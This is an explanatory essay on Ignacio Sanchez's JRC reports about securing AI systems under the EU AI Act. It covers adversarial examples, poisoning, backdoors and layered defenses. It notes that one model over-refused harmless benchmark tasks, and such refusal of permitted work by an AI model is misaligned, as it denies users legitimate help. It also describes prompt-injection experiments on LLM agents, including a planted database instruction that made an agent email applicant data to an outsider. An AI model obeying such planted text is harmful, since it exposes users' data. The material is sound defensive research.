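# Ignacio Sanchez on securing AI: whole-system protection combined with AI-specific defenses

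## Who Ignacio Sanchez is and what the reports argue

Ignacio Sanchez is a cybersecurity researcher at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science and knowledge service. He co-wrote the JRC's main reports on the security of artificial intelligence (AI) under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sets strict requirements, including cybersecurity, for "high-risk" AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The cybersecurity requirement is hard to meet because defenses for AI models themselves are still immature. Sanchez and his co-authors therefore argue that a provider (the company that puts the product on the market) should secure the whole product through risk assessment and several layers of protection, and that technical standards should define how much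 security is enough.

### The researcher and the publications

According to CPDP's *Ignacio Sanchez*, an undated speaker biography from a conference on privacy and data protection, Sanchez has a doctorate in computer engineering and over 15 years' experience in information security. At the time, he led several lines of research on cybersecurity, privacy, data protection and cybercrime in the Cyber and Digital Citizen Security unit of the Joint Research Centre (JRC). By September 2023 he was the contact person for the JRC's report on cybersecurity in the AI Act, at the Cybersecurity and Digital Technologies unit in Ispra, northern Italy. That unit still existed in June 2026, when Igor Nai Fovino was listed as its head in the programme for *AI and Cybersecurity for a Trustworthy Digital Europe*, a JRC event held with Italy's National Research Council. Sanchez is not in the programme, but this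 means little because the speakers were mostly directors, politicians and heads of unit. His post in 2026 remains unconfirmed.

His published work on AI security goes back to January 2020. In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) reviewed the weaknesses of machine learning for policymakers. They proposed an impact assessment modelled on the one in EU data protection law, standard methods for assessing how robust AI models are, the publication of good practice on known vulnerabilities, and more transparency in how developers build models. They also warned that rapid commercial uptake should not hide the lack of effective measures against the risks. The JRC's catalogue lists the report under Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez Martin (2020), with his full name as Jose Ignacio Sanchez Martin.

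The next two texts are about self-driving cars. Dede, Hamon and colleagues wrote *Cybersecurity challenges in the uptake of artificial intelligence in autonomous driving* (2021) jointly for the JRC and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) reports on a JRC workshop held in March 2022, with 14 talks on the safety and security of self-driving vehicles. At the time, testers treated such a vehicle as a black box and ran it through a limited set of traffic and cybersecurity scenarios. The workshop participants wanted more research on how to include individual AI components in the testing of the whole vehicle.

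The central document is *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which the Joint Research Centre published on 11 September 2023. It analyses the Act's cybersecurity requirement and gives guiding principles for meeting it. Sanchez and his co-authors worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal because Parliament and Council were still negotiating the final law. Slides for an ENISA conference also date from 2023.

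*Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, 2024) presented the analysis in the engineering journal *IEEE Access*. The challenges are the diversity and complexity of AI technologies, assessing AI-specific risks, and developing AI systems that are secure by design. The article found no established cybersecurity practices tailored to AI systems. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, 2024), a brief published in October 2024, described what the technical standards supporting the Act should look like. Sanchez is the fourth of its seven authors.

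Sanchez is one of more than seventy people who wrote the JRC's survey of generative AI, *Generative AI Outlook Report* (Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, 2025). Güell Paule (2025), in *GenAI*, announced its launch for 13 June 2025. The survey is Sanchez's latest known publication.

In 2020 the three authors focused largely on the model, asking how to test its robustness and how to certify AI components inside real products. By 2023 the JRC authors held that the Act's requirement applies to the whole system and only indirectly to its parts. They had doubted model-level defenses from the beginning, but they came to a different conclusion about what those doubts mean for anyone who has to comply with a law in the meantime.

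### How far the texts can stand for one person's view

Sanchez is not the first author of any of the reports or the journal article, and his share of the work is not identified in them. The reports also carry a disclaimer. Under the 2020 wording, the scientific output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission", and later JRC reports have a similar notice. It would therefore be wrong to cite them as the Commission's position, even though a Commission service wrote them and their subject is the Commission's own law.

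The reports' arguments can reasonably be read as Sanchez's own position. He co-wrote the 2020 report, both vehicle reports, the 2023 report and the 2024 article with Ronan Hamon and Henrik Junklewitz. A researcher who signs the same line of argument for more than four years, and who answers inquiries about its main statement, presumably agrees with it. Sanchez may not have originated it, however. In *Putting Adversarial Machine Learning to the Test*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2022) argued without him that researchers who study attacks on AI should work on more realistic cases, with a clear connection to actual cybersecurity practice. The 2023 report's thinking is similar and may well have come from them.

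The texts also differ in how well they serve as evidence of Sanchez's views. The 2023 workshop report mostly records what invited experts said. The generative AI survey lists its authors alphabetically, and its editors used the JRC's in-house language-model service to help merge the contributions and even out the style, so its phrasing is poor evidence of any one contributor's view. The September 2023 report and the *IEEE Access* article are the best guides to the position, which can fairly be attributed only to "Sanchez and co-authors".

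### Models, systems and attacks on them

Much of the argument depends on the distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which everyday talk about AI blurs. An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the complete product, made up of one or more models and the interfaces, sensors, databases, networks, pre-processing and monitoring around them. According to the 2023 Joint Research Centre report, models are essential parts of AI systems, but "they do not constitute AI systems on their own".

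In a computer-vision product, for example, the model may be an image classifier, which receives an array of pixels and returns a label with a score. A camera must first supply the image, and software must crop and rescale it. More software then decides what to do with the label, perhaps to brake, open a gate or alert a guard. A chatbot has a language model at its centre, but the user interacts with a web page or an app. Behind it, ordinary code may check the request, add the operator's standing instructions, fetch documents from a database and screen the answer before anyone reads it. An attacker can target any of these parts, and a defender can add safeguards to any of them.

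Abendroth Dias and colleagues apply the same distinction to generative AI. They write that AI cybersecurity is about AI systems rather than single components, and that related assets such as the training data also need protection. But they caution that established security practice, which works well for conventional software, covers only some of the vulnerabilities in generative AI systems.

The study of those additional vulnerabilities is adversarial machine learning, the research field concerned with attacks on machine-learning models and defenses against them. Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, call it the most prominent scientific field for exploring the security of AI, and one that has brought out vulnerabilities with no relevance to traditional information technology. A few of its terms recur in the law and in the JRC texts:

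- An evasion attack is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is an adversarial example.
- Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
- Model poisoning means tampering with a pre-trained model that other developers then build on, for instance by planting a backdoor that stays inactive until a certain word or phrase appears.
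- Confidentiality attacks aim at secrets. The attacker may try to find out whether a given record was in the training data, to reconstruct that data from the model's outputs, or to copy the model's parameters.
- Prompt injection is text that makes a generative model behave in ways its operator did not intend. The user can type it directly, or a third party can hide it in a website or file that the system reads, in which case the user is often the victim.

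### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act sets the cybersecurity requirement alongside requirements for accuracy and robustness. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of all three and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Robustness here means resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers can achieve it through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also address the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

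The fifth and last paragraph covers cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ..." by exploiting the system's vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Solutions for AI-specific weaknesses must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

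This list is longer than the one in the Commission's proposal, the version Sanchez and co-authors had in 2023. The proposal named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Hamon and colleagues had described the vulnerabilities of machine learning under the same three headings in 2020, but the drafters did not necessarily take them from the JRC, as the terms were common in the field. The legislators later added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, and extended the measures beyond prevention and control to include detection and response. The list still does not name prompt injection, although the phrase about inputs designed to make a model err seems broad enough to cover it.

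The final wording allows the whole-system reading. The duty of resilience applies to the system, and the words "where appropriate" make AI-specific measures depend on the case. But the paragraph lists specific attacks on models, so a provider could hardly cite a good firewall and say nothing about them. How demanding this is in practice depends on what the available techniques can do. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, sees pitfalls in the cybersecurity requirement similar to those in the Act's explainability requirements, where the best tools do not yet work for the leading language models.

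Article 8 also softens all the requirements for high-risk systems to some degree. Providers must meet them in light of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", a phrase the European Commission also uses in its request for standards under the Act. In European standardisation, the phrase means what practitioners generally accept as good practice, so a defense published in a research paper last month would not normally qualify.

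### What a harmonised standard does

Article 15 requires "appropriate" security but contains no numbers or test procedures, so providers still have to find out how much is enough. EU product law usually answers such questions through harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the subject explains that these are European technical standards that translate legal requirements into specifications. Three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, develop them at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity.

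Once the standards bodies have finished a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal force. A product that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A provider may comply another way, but must then argue from the Act's general wording that it has complied.

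A standard can have this effect only if it states requirements clearly enough that someone can verify whether a product meets them, according to the October 2024 Joint Research Centre brief that Sanchez co-wrote. Guidance and recommendations alone are not enough. For cybersecurity, Sanchez and his co-authors expect technical and organisational measures that achieve a level of security suited to the AI system's risks. They think some controls can come from existing standards such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which organisations already use to manage information security.

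### The four guiding principles

The 2023 Joint Research Centre report condenses the position into four guiding principles. In plain terms they are:

1. The cybersecurity requirement of the AI Act applies to the AI system as a whole, and not directly to the models inside it.
2. To comply, a provider must carry out a security risk assessment that starts from the design of the system and leads to the measures its risks call for.
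3. Securing an AI system takes an integrated and continuous effort that combines proven cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI.
4. Current techniques for securing AI models have limits, which measures elsewhere in the system can often make up for, though some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply at all.

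## Why defenses inside the model are not enough

Sanchez and his co-authors explained the technical reasons for the fourth principle in 2020. Later measurements largely support them, although research on mathematical guarantees has advanced further than a reader of the 2020 text might expect.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier can show how evasion works. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the label depends on whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose the input is a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A picture of a school bus scores +0.6, and a positive score means "bus". An attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001 (0.01 × 0.01), but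 together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.4. The label is no longer "bus", although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range.

Random noise of the same strength would do almost nothing, because the pixels' effects on the score would mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided the direction of each pixel's change, the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that harmful changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance. A model can therefore do well in everyday use and still be easy to fool on purpose.

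Although deep neural networks are not linear, an attacker can work out how slightly changing each pixel of an image would affect the score, take a small step in the most damaging direction, and repeat. Hamon and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2020 report with a photograph of a school bus. A standard image classifier labelled the original correctly but gave a wrong label with high confidence after an almost invisible change. Keeping the model secret offers little protection, because an attacker can approximate it by sending it queries, and adversarial examples made for one model often work on another. By 2020, researchers had also made physical adversarial examples that still work when the viewpoint and lighting change.

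### Attacks through the training data

Poisoning changes the model's weights, whereas an evasion attack changes only the inputs. Some developers constantly retrain their models on newly collected data, and Hamon and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this by feeding in harmless-looking records that gradually shift the boundary between two labels. Backdoors are harder to notice, because a model that contains one still passes ordinary accuracy tests. Training a large model takes a lot of data and computing power, so many developers start from one that somebody else has trained and inherit whatever that party put into it.

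Training data can also leak out of a finished model. A model's weights store patterns learned from the data, and some of these closely resemble the original records. The 2020 report cites a case in which researchers extracted credit card numbers from a language model built for autocompletion. Regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely, helps only partly. Differential privacy offers stronger protection. In deep learning, developers add noise at each training step so that no single record has much influence on the result, which gives a probabilistic guarantee about how hard it is to recover the data. The noise also reduces the model's accuracy, which can fall sharply at high levels of privacy.

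### Four defenses and where they stop

The 2020 report sorts the defenses against poisoning and evasion into data sanitisation, robust learning, extensive testing and formal verification.

**Data sanitisation** means removing malicious content from the training data before training. Developers can use handwritten rules or a second AI system as a filter, and Hamon and colleagues thought a human might have to step in for very important cases. The method offers no guarantee, because a filter removes only what it can identify as malicious, and gradual poisoning uses records that look harmless individually. It doesn't help with a pre-trained model whose training data the developer never sees, and it doesn't stop evasion, which happens after training.

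**Robust learning** changes the training procedure itself. Its best-known form is adversarial training, in which the developer looks for the most damaging small change to each training example and then teaches the model to get the altered version right. Written as a min-max problem, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

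Here x is an input with correct label y, δ is the change, ε is the largest change allowed, f is the model with parameters θ, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The inner maximum represents the attacker and the outer minimum represents the defender. For a deep network, developers can only approximate the inner maximum. As Brau and colleagues explain, training then minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case penalty, so a stronger attack may find changes that the training missed. The method makes models harder to fool, but developers can measure how much harder only with the attacks available to them.

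The history of defensive distillation, another robust-learning technique, is typical of these defenses. The technique trains a second network on the graded probabilities of a first network instead of on hard labels, which makes the second network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input. Other researchers broke the defense, a later version resisted their attacks, and Hamon and colleagues expected the cycle to continue. They compared it to the long race between attackers and defenders in ordinary cybersecurity and suggested that similar strategies might work for AI. This suggestion was a step towards the whole-system position of 2023.

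The prediction has held up well. Brau and colleagues (including Battista Biggio, one of the first researchers to demonstrate evasion attacks) describe the same pattern for defenses that transform inputs, remove noise or flag anomalies. Researchers show that a new defense works against known attacks, then a stronger attack, or just a better-tuned one, weakens it. Published defenses for language models have generally fared no better against attackers who adapt to them.

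**Extensive testing** means trying the model on several datasets and on difficult cases. One example in the 2020 report is ImageNet-C, which adds artificial snow, fog, blur and sensor noise to photographs. These tests are good at finding failures that would also occur without an attacker, but they cover only the conditions their designers thought to include, so the results can be misleading. For the linear classifier, a noise test would show a shift of about 0.01 and miss the possible shift of 1.0.

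**Formal verification** replaces samples with proof. The property that engineers usually try to prove is local robustness. A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if

$$f(x') = f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

where d measures the distance between two inputs. The words "for every" cover far more altered images than any test could try. For the linear classifier, the proof is a single division. The score is 0.6 and the absolute weights add up to 100, so no change of less than 0.006 per pixel can flip the label.

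Neural networks are much harder to verify, because a verifier has to follow the whole region around x through many non-linear layers. A complete verifier either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. Brau and colleagues report that this task is NP-complete for a common type of network, which makes it too slow for real-time use on all but small networks. Practical verifiers solve an easier, approximate problem and sometimes return "unknown".

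Even a fast verifier could not prove everything a provider wants to know. The maker of a malware detector, for example, would like a proof that no malicious file ever passes as harmless. But Hamon and colleagues point out that nobody has access to all malicious files, including those not yet written, and that no formal definition of "malicious" exists. Engineers therefore prove local robustness around the samples they do have. If they do this for a thousand photographs of buses, the proofs cover only a small neighbourhood around each photograph. A new photograph from another angle differs from all of them by far more than 0.01 in many pixels, so it lies outside every neighbourhood, and the model may be fragile there.

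Collecting more photographs hardly helps. In the example with 10,000 pixels and ε = 0.01, one neighbourhood covers at most 0.02^10,000 of the space of possible images, a decimal with about 17,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. This exaggerates the problem, since almost all possible images are meaningless noise, but nobody has a usable mathematical description of the meaningful ones.

### Measured robustness in 2026

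The best-known benchmark for evasion is RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers tested against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models listed there for four test settings. The table gives the most robust model on each of three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

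| Benchmark | Largest change per colour value | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 3%) | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 (about 3%) | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (about 1.6%) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

After a decade of work, the best model on the leaderboard still gets about a quarter of the attacked images wrong on a task with only ten classes. Its robustness also reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust models with normally trained models of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test setting. This is awkward for providers under the AI Act, because Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy as well as cybersecurity. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag somewhat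 behind current research.

Scores of this kind are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for more ImageNet models under two attacks, using the same 1,000 images and the same limit of 4/255. One model scored 48.4% under the simpler attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Eleven of the models scored between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack, and each scored lower than under the simpler attack.

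A model's robustness also depends on the kind of change made to the image. A model that resists a faint change to every pixel may be much weaker against a strong change to a few. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard using several measures of the size of a change, and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

These benchmarks can overstate the risk because they assume an attacker who knows the model in full and can set every pixel, while somebody standing in front of a camera has far less control. Hamon and Junklewitz called for more realistic attack cases in 2022 for much the same reason. But a weaker attacker does not make the defenses any more mature. If a real attacker fails because the camera is out of reach, the protection comes from the model's surroundings.

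### The case for guarantees inside the model

The best argument against the Joint Research Centre's pessimism comes from networks that developers design from the start to be provable. They rely on the Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how strongly a network can amplify a change in its input. Suppose the score of the winning label exceeds that of the runner-up by a margin M. Then no change smaller than

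$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can alter the label. Size here means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Developers build every layer so that it cannot amplify changes at all, which makes L equal to 1, and they train the network to produce large margins. The proof then costs no more than running the network once.

This solves much of the problem of known inputs, because a product can compute the safe radius for each image as it arrives, including new images. If the radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the attack cannot have changed the label. None of the four defenses in the 2020 report offered this for large networks.

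Most such networks used to have no more than 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them up to two billion and found that results kept improving with size. They measured certified accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under any change to the image within a given radius. On ImageNet, one model reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). A second model, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% and 22.4%, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for an earlier design. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy was 92.7% and certified accuracy at the 36/255 radius was 81.7%.

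The last result is impressive, but the radii are small. An attacker who changes every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 4/255, the most the leaderboard allows, moves the photograph by about 6.1 in the ℓ2 norm, six times the larger of the two ImageNet radii. Brau and colleagues add that a certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that is confidently wrong remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The certificate also takes the trained weights as given, so it does not defend against poisoning.

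Language models largely cannot be certified as robust yet. They use transformers, whose central operation, attention, multiplies the input by itself and so has no fixed limit on how strongly it can amplify a change. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design common in image recognition. It is also unclear what a small radius would mean for text, where changing one word can reverse an instruction.

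An international standard nevertheless now covers formal assessment. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. This common procedure is probably most useful to engineers for small networks with few inputs and known physical limits, such as those that process sensor readings. A provider still has to decide which ε matters for the product. The European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still under development, according to a guide by AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI.

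### Three challenges for compliance

In a 2024 *IEEE Access* article, Hamon and colleagues examine what this means for conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a product meets the law. They find gaps in current approaches and identify three challenges, the first of which is the diversity and complexity of AI technologies. The evidence on certified networks illustrates this challenge. A proof technique that works for a convolutional image classifier fails for a transformer, and a limit on pixel changes is meaningless for a malware detector, so an assessor can hardly apply one test to all AI systems.

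The second challenge is assessing AI-specific risks. Harm depends on who can access the input, what an attacker would gain from a wrong label, and what the rest of the product does with that label. No model benchmark measures any of these, so a robust accuracy of 62% is not a probability of harm.

The third challenge is to develop AI systems that are secure by design, with security considered from the first stage of development. Developers of ordinary software have long worked this way. The 2020 report warned that in machine learning this approach probably means some loss of performance, and Bunzel's comparison measures that loss for image classifiers. A provider that builds on somebody else's pre-trained model has even less freedom to design for security, because the model's developer made the most important design decisions before the project began.

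Hamon and colleagues call for more research and for continuous work to keep legal requirements in line with what the technology can do. Neither is much help to a company that must place a high-risk system on the market in the meantime, so much of the system's protection will have to come from measures outside the model.

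## How risk assessment and layered protection are meant to work

Sanchez and his co-authors want providers to start with the whole product because defenses inside the model are not enough. The 2023 Joint Research Centre report sets out a procedure that begins with the system's design and use and ends with security measures for its parts.

### From a legal duty to a list of controls

Suppose a company sells hospitals software for detecting fractures in X-ray images. The software would usually count as high-risk because EU law already regulates such software as a medical device.

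The provider first describes the architecture and the intended use. An X-ray machine sends an image to a hospital server, software crops and rescales it, the model returns a score, and a radiologist sees the result on a screen and decides what to do. The description also has to include the source of the training data, any pre-trained model the provider started from, and the channel for updates.

Two risk assessments follow. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk product, in which the provider considers how the product could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of these harms can occur without an attacker. If the training data contained few children, for example, the model may miss fractures in children. The separate cybersecurity assessment covers deliberate interference, including who might want the system to fail, which parts they could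 reach, and what would happen if they succeeded. The two assessments overlap, because a missed fracture harms the patient whether or not an attacker caused it, but they require different expertise and often different measures.

Recital 77 of the AI Act mentions a cybersecurity risk assessment, which Article 15 doesn't, for AI systems that also fall under the EU's general cybersecurity law for products with digital elements. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77* page, the assessment should consider attempts by outsiders to alter the system's use, behaviour or performance, including through data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and where relevant the risks to fundamental rights. The opening of the recital, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, lets providers of such systems show compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the essential requirements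 of the other law. The recital fits the second guiding principle well, but recitals only help to interpret a law. This one also wouldn't apply to the fracture detector, because medical devices have their own rules.

The provider then translates the legal requirement into requirements for each component, because no programmer can build "resilience" directly. For example, a programmer can make the server accept files only from registered X-ray machines, and the data team can record where every training image came from. The screen can show the original image next to the model's result, so that the radiologist is more likely to notice a mistake. This step reconciles the first principle with ordinary engineering, because the legal duty still applies to the system while each component has to meet the requirements that the system depends on.

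The provider chooses controls only at this stage, either in the model or around it. Sometimes a control around the model can replace one inside it. If nobody outside the hospital can submit an image, adversarial training may add little security while making the model less accurate on ordinary X-rays. But a firewall can't remove a backdoor that was already in the pre-trained model, so the provider has to vet the supplier or test for the backdoor. The third principle therefore combines proven cybersecurity practice with AI-specific controls. ENISA proposed a similar framework, with layers for general cybersecurity, AI and the particular sector.

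The provider repeats the procedure over the product's lifecycle. New attacks and retraining are reasons to do so, but a change in use can matter just as much. If the hospital starts accepting images that patients send by email, one of the main assumptions behind the model's protection no longer holds, even though the model has not changed.

### Why a high-risk system may carry little cybersecurity risk

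Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act labels a system "high-risk" if EU product law already covers it or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Both criteria concern the harm a bad output could do, not how easily an attacker could cause one.

Sanchez and his co-authors give the example of a system run locally by trained staff, with inputs that no attacker controls. The fracture detector fits as long as its images come straight from the hospital's own machines. An outsider then cannot alter an input or send the many queries needed to copy the model. Some threats remain, including poisoned training data, a dishonest employee and a compromised X-ray machine. Conventional security covers much of this risk, and the provider may be able to justify fairly modest defenses against evasion.

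Now suppose the company puts the same model on a public website where anyone can upload an X-ray. A person who wants to support a false insurance claim can alter an image, check the score, adjust it and try again until the score supports the claim. A competitor can send thousands of images and train a copy on the answers. The model's weights and benchmark results haven't changed, but the provider now needs to limit queries, monitor for suspicious patterns and probably use a more robust model.

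The weak point is the assumption that attackers can't reach the input. A provider has a commercial interest in making that assumption, and it can stop being true even if nobody changes the AI. An assessment that rates the risk as low should therefore record the facts the rating depends on, so someone can check them later.

### How much the layers add

A small calculation with invented numbers, which does not come from the Joint Research Centre report, shows what layers can achieve. Say an attacker has a chance of 0.1 of reaching the model, a chance of 0.6 of fooling it once there, and a chance of 0.2 of getting the wrong output past a final check. The attack succeeds with a probability of

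$$0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.012$$

or about one in 83. The model itself is poor, since it fails more often than not when somebody attacks it, but the product as a whole does reasonably well.

The multiplication is correct only if each number already takes the earlier steps into account. An attacker who has managed to get in may be unusually skilled, or may have stolen a password that also controls the output check. If such an attacker can evade the check with a chance of 0.8, the result is

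$$0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.048$$

which is four times as high. Without any check it would be 0.06. So the same check removes four fifths of the risk when its failures are independent and only one fifth when they are linked. Links of this kind are easy to create by accident. If the check is a second AI model trained on similar images, an adversarial example that fools the first model may well fool the second.

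On the public website the attacker reaches the model every time, so the first probability becomes 1 and a single attempt has a 0.12 chance of success, even with the better check. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 92%. Limiting queries therefore adds protection. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying one, because nobody knows these probabilities precisely for a real product. A benchmark can help estimate only the middle one, and only for the attacks it includes.

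### Language-model agents as a test

The 2023 report concedes that some systems built on emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply using existing measures. Language-model agents are a good test of those measures' limits. An agent reads emails, files and web pages and can also act, for instance by sending messages or paying bills. An attacker only has to leave instructions somewhere the agent will read them. Because outsiders control part of the input by design, agents lack the isolation that protects a locally run system. Agents are not necessarily high-risk by law, as Gardhouse and her co-authors note, but those that are will have to meet Article 15.

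*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called CaMeL, which puts the main barrier outside the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A "privileged" language model sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the notes, have them summarised and send the result. A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values come from untrusted data, and can block an action that breaks a security policy. If the notes contain an instruction to forward everything to a stranger, that instruction may spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

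*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) presents CaMeL as defense in depth and reports that it stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. In the calculation above, CaMeL's interpreter is a layer whose failures are largely independent of the model's, because it is ordinary software and persuasive text has no effect on it. A second language model that checks the same text for attacks would be much less independent.

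This protection can still fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with three agents, each secured with CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. In the applicant database, they planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent included it in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions and sent the email. The researchers then developed multi-CaMeL, which passes instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels and has the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

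They tested both versions on MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 task runs under attack for each model and configuration. They measured the completion rates on 97 tasks without attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
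|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Multi-CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4.1 from more than a third to none, but the model also lost more than two thirds of the tasks it could previously complete. Stronger models did better. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like a security test, but with those refusals left out, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Even so, a capable model doesn't guarantee a small loss. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost 8 percentage points under multi-CaMeL and Fable 5 lost about 20.

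GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on MultiAgentDojo without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL brought no measurable security gain and lowered its task performance by 20.6 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is safe, because large-scale tests with attackers who adapt have found successful attacks on every leading model. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on which attacks a benchmark contains. Whether that protection justifies the drop in performance depends on what the agent is allowed to do, which the risk assessment should establish.

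Most of the lost tasks were lost because the privileged model must write its program before it sees any data, so it can't respond when a file requires an unexpected extra step. Sometimes an agent also received data for a slightly different period or machine than it had requested and carried on as if nothing were wrong. In a high-risk system, that would be an accuracy problem, and Article 15 also requires accuracy.

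Some AgentDojo tasks can't be completed under attack, whatever the defense. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to pay a bill from a file in which the planted text has replaced the payment details. Such tasks make completion rates under attack hard to interpret, but they don't affect the rates in the table.

CaMeL has a more serious limit for anyone who has to comply with Article 15, because it protects the agent's choice of actions, while the law also covers attempts to alter a system's outputs. If an agent summarises case files for a court, planted text couldn't make it send the file to anyone, but it could still slant the summary. Security policies that restrict where data go wouldn't make the summary true, and Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without any security policies. Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's prepared branches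 the agent follows, and the current interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies between values.

So the concession in the 2023 report still applies, but to fewer systems than it might have in 2023. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds, finding that language models may fall short of both legal security obligations and good practice. His remedies include secondary systems around the model and, in certain situations, not using the technology. Providers have some time to decide, since the high-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

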